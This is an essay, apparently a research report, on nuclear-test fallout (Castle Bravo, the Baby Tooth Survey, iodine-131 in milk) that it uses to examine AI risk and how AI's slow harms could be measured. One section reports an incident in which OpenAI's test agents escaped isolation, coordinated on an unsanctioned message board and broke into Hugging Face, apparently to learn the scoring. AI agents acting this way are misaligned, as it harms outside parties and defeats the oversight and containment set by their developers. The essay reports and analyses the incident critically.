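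One of Eisenbud's automatic meters went off the top of its scale at 2.50 p.m. on Rongerik, a nearby atoll where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. The news reached the command ship at about 4 p.m., but officers there doubted it because these meters often broke down and an aircraft that should have been near Rongerik had reported clean air. The aircraft had changed its route and never went there. That evening the commanders ordered two survey flights, but mistakes in the radio room delayed both orders by about 12 hours.

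Soon after midnight the servicemen received an order to stay inside metal buildings, but the people of Rongelap received no message. The next morning an officer flew to Rongerik to check the meter, found dangerous radiation and started evacuating the Americans on his own initiative. Monitors reached Rongelap that evening, told people to wash and stay indoors, and left. A destroyer and a seaplane took the islanders away on the morning of 3 March, about 50 hours after the explosion.

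The task force estimated that people on Rongelap received about 130 R (roughly 1.3 gray), nearly twice the dose at which radiation sickness can begin. Many felt sick. Over the following weeks some lost hair, and burns appeared where the powder had touched their skin. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders from three atolls but left about 400 people on a fourth, Ailuk, because the expected lifetime dose there was just under 20 R, although the limit for the task force's own staff was 3.9 R. Two ships were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that evacuating Ailuk would have cut the dose to a third.

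### The Lucky Dragon and its ash

The Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion. The Nuclear Museum puts it inside the official danger zone, while the National Security Archive puts it 14 miles outside and Kunkle and Ristvet about 25. Eisenbud thought the boat's log looked authentic but could be off by five or ten miles, which would still leave the boat outside the zone by either of those estimates. The zone existed to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. American radar and patrol planes failed to detect the boat, and the US government learned of it only after it returned to Japan on 14 March.

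Strauss suggested to President Eisenhower's press secretary that the fishing boat was probably a "Red spy ship". American specialists offered to help treat the crew but, for security reasons, wouldn't tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained. To find out how much ash had fallen, Japanese scientists sprinkled sugar on different surfaces and asked the fishermen, one at a time, which looked most like the deck. Later research estimated the men's exposure at 290 R.

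The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning. American doctors at the time blamed his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. Two-thirds of the crew caught infectious hepatitis. The doctors may have been right about the immediate cause, but he was in hospital because of the fallout.

The radiochemist Kimura also used the ash to work out how the bomb worked. When Eisenbud arrived in Tokyo in March, Kimura told him that he had found uranium-237 in the ash. This isotope forms when a very fast neutron hits uranium-238, the common form of uranium, and knocks out two neutrons. It lasts only days, so the bomb must have made it. Kimura inferred that neutrons from fusion had struck a large amount of ordinary uranium and split much of it. He had worked this out in a couple of days, though very few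 people in the United States knew it.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb, reached the same conclusion from the boat's samples. By 1955 he had published an account of the three stages, in which fission starts fusion and fusion then causes more fission. His account implied that each test of this kind could spread hundreds of kilograms of fission products. The public might have assumed that hydrogen bombs were fairly clean, because fusion itself leaves no fission products.

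Meanwhile the US government minimised the harm. In April representatives of the Marshall Islands asked the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to ensure better precautions and compensation. The US replied that the suggestions were reasonable but that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. In May the AEC warned in a confidential report on the fishermen that it would be "unwise to assume" that all of them would recover. The US published no detailed statement on Bravo's fallout until February 1955, nearly a year after the test. Eisenbud thought the delay came from disagreement over what to say, since anyone could lay the fallout pattern over a map of Europe and see that a bomb dropped on a Soviet airbase might kill people in friendly countries. Taylor said more harshly that officials had told the public not to worry, when "obviously we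 didn't know what the hell we were doing".

### The study of the islanders

On 8 March, five days after the people of Rongelap left, the military set up Project 4.1 to study the effects of fallout on them. Tony de Brum, a Marshallese senator, later cited the project's appearance in a document dated November 1953 as evidence that the United States had planned the study before the test. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that staff added the entry to the old document after an April 1954 memorandum. An earlier Project 4.1 would have exposed mice to neutrons, but planners had dropped it a year before the test. Wellerstein also finds no real evidence that the exposure was deliberate.

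But the islanders had good reason to feel like experimental subjects. Thomas Shipman, the head of the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that "purely by luck, good or bad" the programme had obtained unusually good results on humans. The project's doctors advised that the people of Rongelap should receive no further radiation for at least 12 years. The islanders went home after three years, when the radiation there was still about eight times the natural level. In 1985 more than 300 people left Rongelap again, on a Greenpeace ship. Kunkle and Ristvet reject several claims about Bravo, but they consider it beyond doubt that the fallout injured the people evacuated after the test, especially the children.

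### Nielsen's "Castle Bravo problem"

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), who once worked at Los Alamos, defines the "Castle Bravo problem" as dangerous capabilities that are latent in nature and that people don't understand well enough until it is too late. His other examples include asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In these cases the inventors meant well, and critics made little headway because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute.

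Nielsen's concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that learns to do nearly all intellectual work far better than people. ASI could speed up science and so reveal unsuspected dangers sooner. Most writing about catastrophic AI risk is about systems that escape human control, which Nielsen finds plausible but considers a special case. He argues that any deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends, and he thinks ASI is very likely to find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He admits that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions about this.

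He argues that training AI models to behave well therefore can't be enough, just as nobody prevents fires by making matches safe. Societies control fire through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on them. Safeguards inside a model are also fragile, because anyone with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it to remove them.

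Nielsen then asks who will pay for the wider kind of safety. Markets supply a lot of safety when failures harm customers quickly and customers can see the cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, partly because crashes are so bad for business. AI companies have a similar motive to prevent their chatbots from abusing people the way Microsoft's Tay did in 2016. But markets do badly when harm takes a long time to appear, as with cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. Nielsen expects many of the harms from ASI to be of this kind. He thinks they will stay hidden in the models for a long time and result from the progress of a whole field, so no one company will be clearly responsible. He also thinks that the safety work companies can profit from makes AI more useful, which speeds up the discovery of dangers that markets don't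 pay anyone to prevent.

He has no complete solution and says nobody else does either. He favours more monitoring, with cryptographic methods that would let inspectors check for a specific danger without gaining power over everyone they inspect. He also admires Rotblat, who went on to lead the Pugwash conferences, where scientists worked on reducing nuclear danger, which no market paid them to do.

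Nielsen's account of markets is the strongest part of the essay, and the history of fallout supports it better than he says. Kodak could trace its losses and threaten to sue, so the AEC gave it warnings that families with contaminated milk did not get. Though the AEC wasn't a business, it responded to the same kind of pressure. Bravo became public because of the boat. Wellerstein thinks that if only islanders had been exposed, the AEC might have kept the accident quiet for a while.

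Bravo is a weaker example of a capability latent in nature. Nielsen attributes the disaster to the lithium error, but an explosion of the predicted 6 megatons would also have contaminated Rongelap, and Eisenbud's group had expected fallout far from the test site. Nielsen acknowledges that his other examples also had critics at the time. Better monitoring would help with dangers that nobody suspects, but the officers on Rongerik didn't believe the readings from a working meter.

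He also goes too far when he calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system an oxymoron. Unlike a match, a model that runs only on its developer's computers can refuse a request. Nielsen expects this to delay the dangers only briefly. The length of the delay depends on how soon others can build or copy an equally capable model. Courts can also make companies pay for harm to third parties, which would give companies a reason to prevent it. But someone has to prove what caused the harm, which is very difficult when the harm is slow.

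### Would a safety factor have been enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the lithium error to make a narrower point. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, describes how Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. He took few visible precautions, but he understood chain reactions. He let each generation of neutrons be 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. After 28 minutes (14 doublings) it had risen 16,000-fold, as he expected, and he shut the reactor down. If he had raised the multiplication factor by about another 0.65 per cent, the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to stop.

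Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bravo to show that even a seemingly precise theory can miss something. They argue that if Fermi's reactor had contained a surprise like lithium-7, part of Chicago might now be an exclusion zone. They add that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his reactor.

Bravo's yield was only 2.5 times the prediction, which an ordinary engineering safety factor would have covered. Ogle's margin protected the aircrews from blast and heat, which he could calculate from the yield. It would not have helped the people of Rongelap, because the forecast there was wrong about where the fallout would land, and tripling a predicted dose of almost nothing still gives almost nothing. The islanders needed ships close by and advice about water, which would have been useful however wrong the forecast was.

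The objection therefore weakens Bravo as evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, since a rough margin did protect people from the error they cite. It doesn't refute their argument about AI. A safety factor works only when there is a quantity to multiply and a wide gap between the useful level and the dangerous one. In Fermi's reactor, that gap was less than 1 per cent. Nobody has shown whether AI has a similar threshold, and we can't settle the question by studying the reactor or the bomb.

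### A break-in during an AI test

In July 2026 an AI test also had effects outside the test site. While OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

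The comparison with Bravo is this report's own. In both cases the organisers wanted to learn what a powerful new system could do, and outsiders' safety depended on an assumption about containment. Bravo's planners assumed that debris in the stratosphere would not come down nearby, and OpenAI assumed that the agents in its test were isolated. Neither Hugging Face nor the people of Rongelap had agreed to take part.

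But people noticed the break-in quickly. A computer intrusion does its damage at once and usually leaves records, so engineers can repair the system and investigators can work out what happened without following the victims for decades to see whether they fall ill. METR published its findings the next month, whereas thirteen years after Bravo, Eisenbud had still never seen a comprehensive official report on the fallout at Rongelap.

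By Nielsen's criteria, companies have good reason to prevent this kind of harm, because it was quick and visible and everyone knew whose agents were responsible. California sued OpenAI over it in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The break-in is good evidence that the containment of an AI test can fail. But we can learn little from it about whether a company would notice a harm that built up slowly among its users, because such a harm would not set off an alarm or give any one victim an obvious reason to complain.

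## Strontium-90 and the Baby Tooth Survey: measuring a slow build-up

The meter on Rongerik registered Bravo's fallout within hours. Bravo and other tests also threw strontium-90 into the stratosphere, and it fell on pastures around the world over the following years in amounts too small for anyone to notice. To measure how much people were absorbing, scientists needed human bones or teeth. The AEC collected bones in secret, a United Nations committee pooled what governments would give it, and volunteers in St. Louis asked children for their baby teeth.

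### From grass to bone

Strontium is just below calcium in the periodic table, and living things take up the two in much the same way. Strontium-90 that lands on pasture gets into the grass, then the cow, then the milk, and in people it ends up in bones and teeth. About half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet for parents, *Baby Tooth Survey*.

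De Chadarevian (2024), in *Collecting data on a global scale*, explains why researchers worried more about strontium-90 than about other isotopes. Iodine-131 decays quickly, which led them to underrate it, and the body soon gets rid of caesium-137. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years (28 in older sources) and leaves bone slowly. Even if a bone replaced 8 per cent of its mineral every year, about the fastest rate recorded for the spine, half of the strontium-90 would remain after nearly seven years. Meanwhile, it emits beta particles close to the marrow, where blood cells form. Wartime animal experiments had linked it to leukaemia and bone cancer.

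### Project Sunshine and the UN committee

The AEC and the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, began Project Sunshine in 1953 to find out how much strontium-90 the tests had spread around the world. *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)* (Wellerstein, 2012) lists some of the first samples, including Wisconsin cheese, a cat from Montana, a stillborn baby from Chicago and "rib from a Harvard man". According to ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History*, the project went on to take material from more than 1,500 bodies in half a dozen countries. Many were babies, and most of their parents did not know.

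The AEC told foreign doctors that it was studying natural radioactivity. In December 1953, one of its scientists defended this story as "merely incomplete, not false" because the laboratory would also measure radium (Deseret News' *Skulduggery used to collect human tissue for fallout tests*). Willard Libby, the chemist who led the project and later sat on the commission, told a secret meeting in 1955 that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country, The Spokesman-Review reported.

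Secrecy also weakened the science. The project relied on American diplomats and military bases for its samples, so the collection was haphazard. It did find that strontium-90 had spread fairly evenly, and it introduced a unit of measurement, one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. (A picocurie is the amount in which about two atoms decay per minute.) Officials called this unit the "sunshine unit" until ridicule made them change the name.

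In December 1954 Hans Bethe urged Libby to publish the fallout data, because he thought the truth would "greatly allay the fears of the public". But the data might reveal how the hydrogen bomb worked, so Bethe had asked Philip Morrison, a colleague without access to secrets, to work out from press reports how much of Bravo's energy came from fission. Morrison estimated at most 0.6 megatons. The true figure was 10, and Bethe concluded that the data were safe to release. Morrison's mistake was weak evidence for this, since Kimura in Tokyo had already worked out the main point from the Lucky Dragon's ash. The AEC began releasing the results in 1956.

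By then the UN had set up a scientific committee with members from fifteen countries, partly to head off a proposal by India and others to stop the tests at once. The committee relied on material from national programmes, and 53 per cent of what it examined for its first report, in 1958, was American or British. Comparing countries was hard because milk was a good guide to exposure in Europe but not in Asia, where people drank little of it, and bones were scarce everywhere. The committee also began to calculate a "collective dose", which adds up small individual doses across a population. Its 1962 report was much more alarming than the first and called for an end to testing.

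### Three hundred thousand teeth

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that public health agencies everywhere collect baby teeth. The worldwide census never came about, but the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a new group of scientists and local volunteers, began collecting teeth in St. Louis that December. People there had reason to be interested, because the US Public Health Service had just tested milk in five cities and found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis.

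The committee had to collect teeth quickly. Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so the teeth falling out in 1958 had formed in about 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb. These teeth were the baseline for later measurements, and within a year or two families would have thrown them away.

Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, recruited schools, dentists, libraries and television stations. Parents filled in a card with the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant and what milk the baby drank. Each child got a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* recounts that some children also wanted the fifty cents the tooth fairy would have paid. By 1970 the committee had more than 300,000 teeth.

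A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, so the scientists sorted the teeth by type, birth date, place and feeding, crushed each batch into powder and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium. To check that teeth were a fair substitute for bone, Harold Rosenthal, the survey's chemist, compared the strontium-90 in tooth buds and jawbone from 62 fetuses and found an average ratio of 0.99 (Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*). Unlike bone, the crown of a tooth keeps its mineral once it has formed, so it records what the child was absorbing when the crown formed.

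Rosenthal could even predict the level in a tooth from the level in milk. The two are proportional, and for a bottle-fed baby's front teeth the multiplier is

0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64.

The strontium-90 in a baby tooth can be predicted from the level in milk by treating the parts of the crown that form before and after birth separately. Before birth, 32 per cent of the crown forms. The mother's whole diet has about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk does, and the fetus ends up with 0.18 of the level in her diet. The other 68 per cent forms after birth, when the baby lives on milk and ends up with roughly 0.8 of the level in the milk. Milk in St. Louis peaked at an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964, which gives a prediction of about 13 for the teeth, compared with the 10.6 that Rosenthal measured.

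The average rose steeply with year of birth, from 0.188 for bottle-fed children born in late 1951 to 0.588 for those born in late 1954. It reached 2.79 for children born in 1957 and 10.6 for those born around the end of 1963. Published figures for the whole increase range from twentyfold to a hundredfold, mainly because each is a ratio to a starting level close to zero.

Witner and Mangano report in *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* that the level of strontium-90 in baby teeth halved within four years of the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests. Radioactive decay would have removed only about 9 per cent in that time. Most of the drop must have come from less new fallout landing on the grass, which is good evidence that the ban worked.

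### Did the teeth bring about the test ban?

The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the treaty, and de Chadarevian thinks it influenced American opinion more than the UN's reports did. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that Kennedy's science adviser received the results and discussed them with him. Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, told the Senate in August 1963 that the build-up of fallout in people was a critical reason to support the treaty. The story that Kennedy telephoned Louise Reiss at home is based on her son's memory.

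But the most dramatic figures came too late to influence anyone, because children born in 1963 kept their front teeth until about 1970. Reiss's 1961 paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, had shown the threefold rise up to 1954, and by 1963 Rosenthal had found a sevenfold rise up to 1957. Measurements of milk showed the same danger without a seven-year delay. The public was also already worried. Adlai Stevenson had campaigned for a test ban in the 1956 presidential election, two years before the survey began. The Women Strike for Peace, which historians often mention as a response to the survey, took place on 1 November 1961. Reiss's paper appeared on 24 November, so any influence must have come through earlier publicity.

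The survey probably made the test ban treaty easier to ratify. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped to found the committee, recalled that letters from parents impressed senators because the writers were so well informed and "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'". Commoner was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what the survey added to the milk data, which was evidence that the strontium was in the children themselves. There is much less reason to think that Kennedy would have refused to sign the treaty without the survey, especially since the treaty let both superpowers go on testing underground.

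### Pauling, Teller and the smallest doses

The teeth measured children's exposure, but nobody could tell from them how many children would fall ill. In 1958 the Public Health Service reassured people that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would bring them to only about a quarter of the safe limit, which assumed that a safe limit existed.

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, had challenged that assumption in *Science* the year before. In four groups of people exposed to radiation, he found that leukaemia rose in proportion to dose. Since experiments had found no threshold for mutations at doses down to 25 R, he argued that leukaemia probably had none either. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, calls this the first serious challenge to the idea of a safe dose for cancer. Applying Lewis's argument to fallout still required a large extrapolation,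 because most people received far less than 25 R from it.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the same institute, used Lewis's figures to estimate deaths. He took the lifetime risk of leukaemia from the strontium-90 of 50 megatons of fission to be 5 in a million. Multiplying this by a world population of 2.5 billion gives 12,500 cases, which he rounded to 10,000. By this estimate, one more large bomb, with 5 megatons of fission, would cause about 1,000 deaths. He later said that the tests up to 1958 would eventually lead to about a million seriously defective children and two million deaths of embryos and newborns.

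Those larger numbers depended heavily on judgement. In a March 1962 letter, Pauling (1962) halved another geneticist's estimates of birth defects and infant deaths to allow for new experimental results. Taken at face value, the results would have justified dividing by four, but he thought they needed verification. For carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years, he calculated the harm twice, assuming 100 million and then 300 million births a year. Either choice changes the answer by a factor of two or three. Studies of the atomic bomb survivors' children have since found no elevated risk, so his genetic estimates have held up less well than the cancer estimates.

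Edward Teller and his colleague Albert Latter replied in *Life* magazine that small doses were not necessarily harmful and "may conceivably be helpful". According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, they wrote that a luminous watch dial could give its wearer far more radiation than fallout did, and that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Pauling and Teller also debated on television in 1958 (*Fallout and Disarmament*).

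Much of the disagreement was about whether to count the risk to one person or the total harm. Teller's comparisons with wearing a watch or being an ounce overweight described the risk to one person. Pauling agreed that this risk was small and put fallout's effect at perhaps 1 per cent of that of other causes, but he multiplied it by the world's population. He estimated that four million babies a year were born with gross defects and that natural radiation caused about 5 per cent of these, or 200,000. If fallout added 1 per cent to natural radiation, and harm was proportional to dose, there would be 2,000 more such births a year, though no parent could have noticed the change in risk. Critics of testing added that people choose to smoke or wear a watch, but nobody had asked them about the fallout.

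The factual disagreement was about whether harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, and counting cases could not settle it. If 1 person in 200 gets leukaemia anyway and fallout adds Pauling's 5 in a million, a study would have to follow 800 million people for life before the 4,000 extra cases were even twice the chance variation in the 4 million ordinary ones. It would also need a comparison group of 800 million otherwise similar people who had eaten no fallout, and no such group existed. Teller acknowledged that "we may never know" the effect of so small a cause (Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *50% Increase in Cancer for Male Baby Boomers*). He took this as a reason not to worry, but it is equally a reason not to claim that the harm is zero.

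### The teeth and later cancers

Members of the St. Louis committee wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but never did, because the laboratory could not test single teeth accurately. It crushed the teeth in batches instead, which gave good averages but made it impossible to connect a child's strontium-90 with that child's later illness.

In 2001 staff at Washington University found boxes of forgotten teeth in a storage bunker, still in labelled envelopes. There were about 100,000 teeth by the latest count. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a group that mainly studies nuclear reactors. Ten years later the project reported that the teeth of 20 men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as those of 40 healthy men.

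This is weak evidence. Twenty teeth is very few, and the result would turn up by luck about once in 25 tries. The project also tested people who had survived cancer and found no significant difference (St. Louis Post-Dispatch, 2009). If strontium-90 had caused the cancers, survivors' teeth should probably have shown some excess too. In *Incisors in the heartland* (2011), the project's director, Mangano, wrote that its studies were "not yet conclusive", and ten years later nobody had tried to replicate them. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) found higher recent cancer mortality in several high-fallout areas than in the states with the least fallout. But places differ in many other ways, such as how much people smoke, and the paper calls its analysis preliminary. It proposes measuring strontium-90 in the teeth of many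 more people who have died, which would be a better test.

The most useful recent study of the tooth donors used their old address cards rather than strontium-90 measurements. During and after the war, a company in St. Louis refined uranium for bombs, and its waste leaked into Coldwater Creek, north of the city. The government acknowledged the contamination only in the late 1980s. Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, traced 4,209 of the donors and used the cards to establish where they had lived as children. The cards were valuable because parents had filled them in before anyone suspected the creek. Of the donors who had lived within a kilometre of it, 30 per cent reported having had cancer, compared with 24 per cent of those who had lived more than 20 kilometres away. For cancers that radiation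 is known to cause in people exposed as children, the odds were 85 per cent higher after adjusting for income and other differences. However, only 139 people had lived so close, and the study could include only donors who were still alive to answer.

### What would serve as the teeth for AI?

This report's comparison of the survey with AI does not come from any source it cites. Baby teeth suited the survey because each one forms at a known time, hardly changes afterwards and is no longer needed once it falls out. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a company's log of how each person has used its product. Logs are dated and tied to individuals, and like teeth they record exposure rather than harm. But companies control the logs, and reading people's conversations invades their privacy far more than testing a tooth does. The logs also miss AI that people encounter without choosing to,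 such as in a worksheet their teacher generated with it.

A log of chatbot use would still need a consistent unit. A picocurie of strontium-90 was the same amount in 1951 and 1963, but what an hour with a chatbot represents depends on the chatbot and what the person does with it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial in which some tools answered questions about deadlines, some coached students through problems while withholding the answer, and others set practice exams, so total hours across them would mean very little.

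More than a billion people use AI, so unexposed groups are also scarce, and people who avoid it probably differ from users in other ways. Researchers can get round this for short periods by choosing at random who gets a tool. Three such trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 reached very different results:

- In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile (Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026)).
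- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those without one. Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, found that students seldom used the tutor.
- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) reported this in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a study of 30 instructors.

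These results are compatible because the tutors, students and outcomes were all different. Averaging the three would be like averaging the radiation doses from milk, a luminous watch and an X-ray. The Sierra Leone estimate is also imprecise, because the trial had only 48 classrooms. The p-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range from just above zero to about half a standard deviation. None of the three studies lasted long enough to detect an effect that takes years to build up, and it would be hard to keep the control group from using other chatbots in a longer trial.

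Researchers therefore rely mostly on surveys to study slow effects, but surveys have the opposite weakness. 404 Media reported in November 2026 that Gallup had questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot as a friend. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show how lonely people were before they started using AI this way.

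### What a baseline study would need

A better study would start with people who have not yet used AI much. Such adults are already hard to find in rich countries, though some older material survives, including exam scripts, surveys that asked the same questions about loneliness, and archives of text from before generative AI. Researchers can still study young children this way if they record how the children read, write and get on with friends before they begin to use chatbots. As in St. Louis, the opportunity passes quickly for each age group. Researchers should also keep each child's records separate and store more than they can analyse now. The St. Louis scientists could not follow up the teeth they had pooled, but those left in envelopes were still useful sixty years later.

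Funding should come from someone with no stake in the answer. Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists the data as unavailable for public use. The company that sells an AI tutor for school science paid for a British trial of it, which found short-term gains. The paper on that trial, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), openly reports the dropouts and the short follow-up, so company funding does not make a study worthless. But a company has little reason to pay for a ten-year search for harm from its own product. Public money, on the other hand, can run out. The Public Health Service paid for much of the St. Louis work, and the survey ended in 1970 when its grants ended, just as children were losing the teeth from the worst years.

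Researchers also have to keep measuring, because AI products change so fast. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* recommends many small trials, repeated as the technology develops. That would work for quick effects such as exam results, but to measure slow ones, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every year.

Swiss health authorities have measured strontium-90 in the teeth of children born from 1950 onwards, though budget cuts left a gap for those born between 1972 and 1980. They restarted the programme after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* (Froidevaux and Haldimann, 2008) reports that the programme strongly reassured the Swiss that the accident had not significantly contaminated their food with strontium-90. Regular measurements of AI's effects could be useful in the same way, since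 at present nobody can show that a suspected slow harm is absent.

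## Iodine-131 in milk: harm visible only in statistics

Iodine-131 turned out to be the main health threat from the nuclear tests in Nevada. Researchers had underrated it because it decays so quickly. People received most of their iodine-131 dose within two months of each explosion.

Those tests began on 27 January 1951 and went on, with gaps, until 1962. In 1948 an Air Force meteorologist had told the committee choosing a site that the East Coast would be better, because American winds mostly blow from the west. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), in *Let Them Drink Milk*, report that the committee chose the West because the weapons laboratories were nearby. (Both worked for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, the group that publicised the warnings to film makers.)

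The director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) told the Senate that ninety of the tests released almost all of the iodine, about 150 million curies (Klausner 1997, in *Estimated Exposures and Thyroid Doses Received by the American People from Iodine-131*). A 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain released at most 27,000 curies, and officials there had all the milk from 200 square miles thrown away. The US government never ordered anyone to dump milk because of the tests.

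### From pasture to thyroid

Like strontium-90, the iodine reached children through grass, cows and milk. A cow grazes a large area each day, so it takes in far more iodine than a person standing in the same field. In people, much of the iodine goes to the thyroid, a small gland in the neck that uses it to make hormones.

Harold Knapp of the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch worked out how large the dose could be (Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products from Nevada*). Measurements from 1962 showed that the iodine in milk peaked about four days after fallout landed and then halved roughly every five days. That is faster than iodine-131 decays, because wind and rain also remove it from the grass. Knapp calculated the thyroid dose in rads as

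1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × *L* × *T* × *f* × *I*₀ / *M*.

Here *L* is the number of litres a person drinks per day, *T* is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to halve, and *f* is the fraction of the iodine that reaches the thyroid. *I*₀ is the starting level in the milk, in picocuries per litre, and *M* is the weight of the thyroid in grams, which is about 2 for an infant. For an infant who drinks a litre a day, with *T* = 5, *f* = 0.3 and *I*₀ = 267,000, the dose is 34 rads. An adult's thyroid is about ten times as heavy, so an adult who drank the same milk would receive about a tenth of the dose.

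### Why the monitors missed it

The AEC's monitors mostly measured gamma rays in the open air. Knapp gave an example of what this left out. Suppose fallout arrives 12 hours after a test and produces a reading of 1 milliroentgen per hour. Since the radiation falls as *t*^(−1.2), a person who stayed outdoors would receive at most 5 × 12 × 1 = 60 milliroentgens. Allowing for time indoors reduces this to about 30, or 0.03 rads, which is less than people get from natural sources in a year. But a small child who drinks a litre of local milk a day would receive between 1.6 and 7.4 rads to the thyroid, 50 to 250 times as much.

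Radiation readings could look normal even when milk was contaminated. Field monitors could not reliably distinguish less than 0.01 milliroentgens per hour from the natural background. Four days after a test, a reading at that limit could correspond to 1,000 to 5,000 picocuries per litre of milk, which a laboratory could easily have detected.

Early attempts to test milk were poor. In 1953, the Public Health Service sampled milk in St. George, Utah, by buying a carton in a shop, although most people in the area drank milk from their own or their neighbours' cows. One of the service's monitors later recalled that the laboratory treated milk with an acid that removed all the iodine. National programmes to monitor milk existed by the late 1950s, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests*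 (1999), but they still missed some contamination. After the 1962 test Small Boy, official monitors found at most 9,000 picocuries per litre, while Knapp saw evidence of 200,000 or more in some places east of Salt Lake City.

To show that the AEC knew of the danger, Ortmeyer and Makhijani cite a 1953 study of iodine in sheep's milk, a 1954 warning in a dairy journal and a 1955 United Nations conference paper, which argued that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was ten thousand times too high for grazing animals. Most of this evidence appeared after the 1953 tests, which gave St. George its heaviest fallout. So it's plausible that officials did not understand the danger of milk in 1953, but much less plausible that they still didn't during the 1957 tests.

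### Knapp's warning

In October 1962 Charles Dunham, head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, sent Knapp a memorandum on the thyroid doses of American children. The archive's catalogue entry, *Charles L. Dunham memorandum to Harold A. Knapp, October 24, 1962*, lists it as for official use only. Five months later Knapp applied his 1962 measurements to a test called Harry, which had dropped fallout on St. George on 19 May 1953, and estimated that infants there had received 76 to 380 rads to the thyroid. A June 1963 version raised the estimate to 120 to 440 rads. In 1959, Congress had heard that the average thyroid dose from fallout was 0.2 to 0.4 rads.

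Ortmeyer and Makhijani say that the AEC tried to suppress the report. It eventually came out with an attached review that warned readers to treat the report's conclusions with "considerable reservation". By then Knapp had moved to a research institute at the Pentagon, from which he sent Dunham a reply to the AEC's safety officials (Knapp 1963).

The reservations had some basis, since Knapp was using a few measurements from 1962 to estimate what had happened nine years earlier. But another estimate, which compared radioactivity in the air, gave 68 rads, give or take a factor of four. Even 17 rads, the bottom of that range, was a good reason to examine the children.

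But when milk in Utah exceeded the federal radiation limits in 1962, the Federal Radiation Council, which had set them, announced that they did not apply to fallout. It argued that exposures many times higher "would not result in a detectable increase in the incidence of disease". This may have been true, but the exposures could still have caused some cases of disease.

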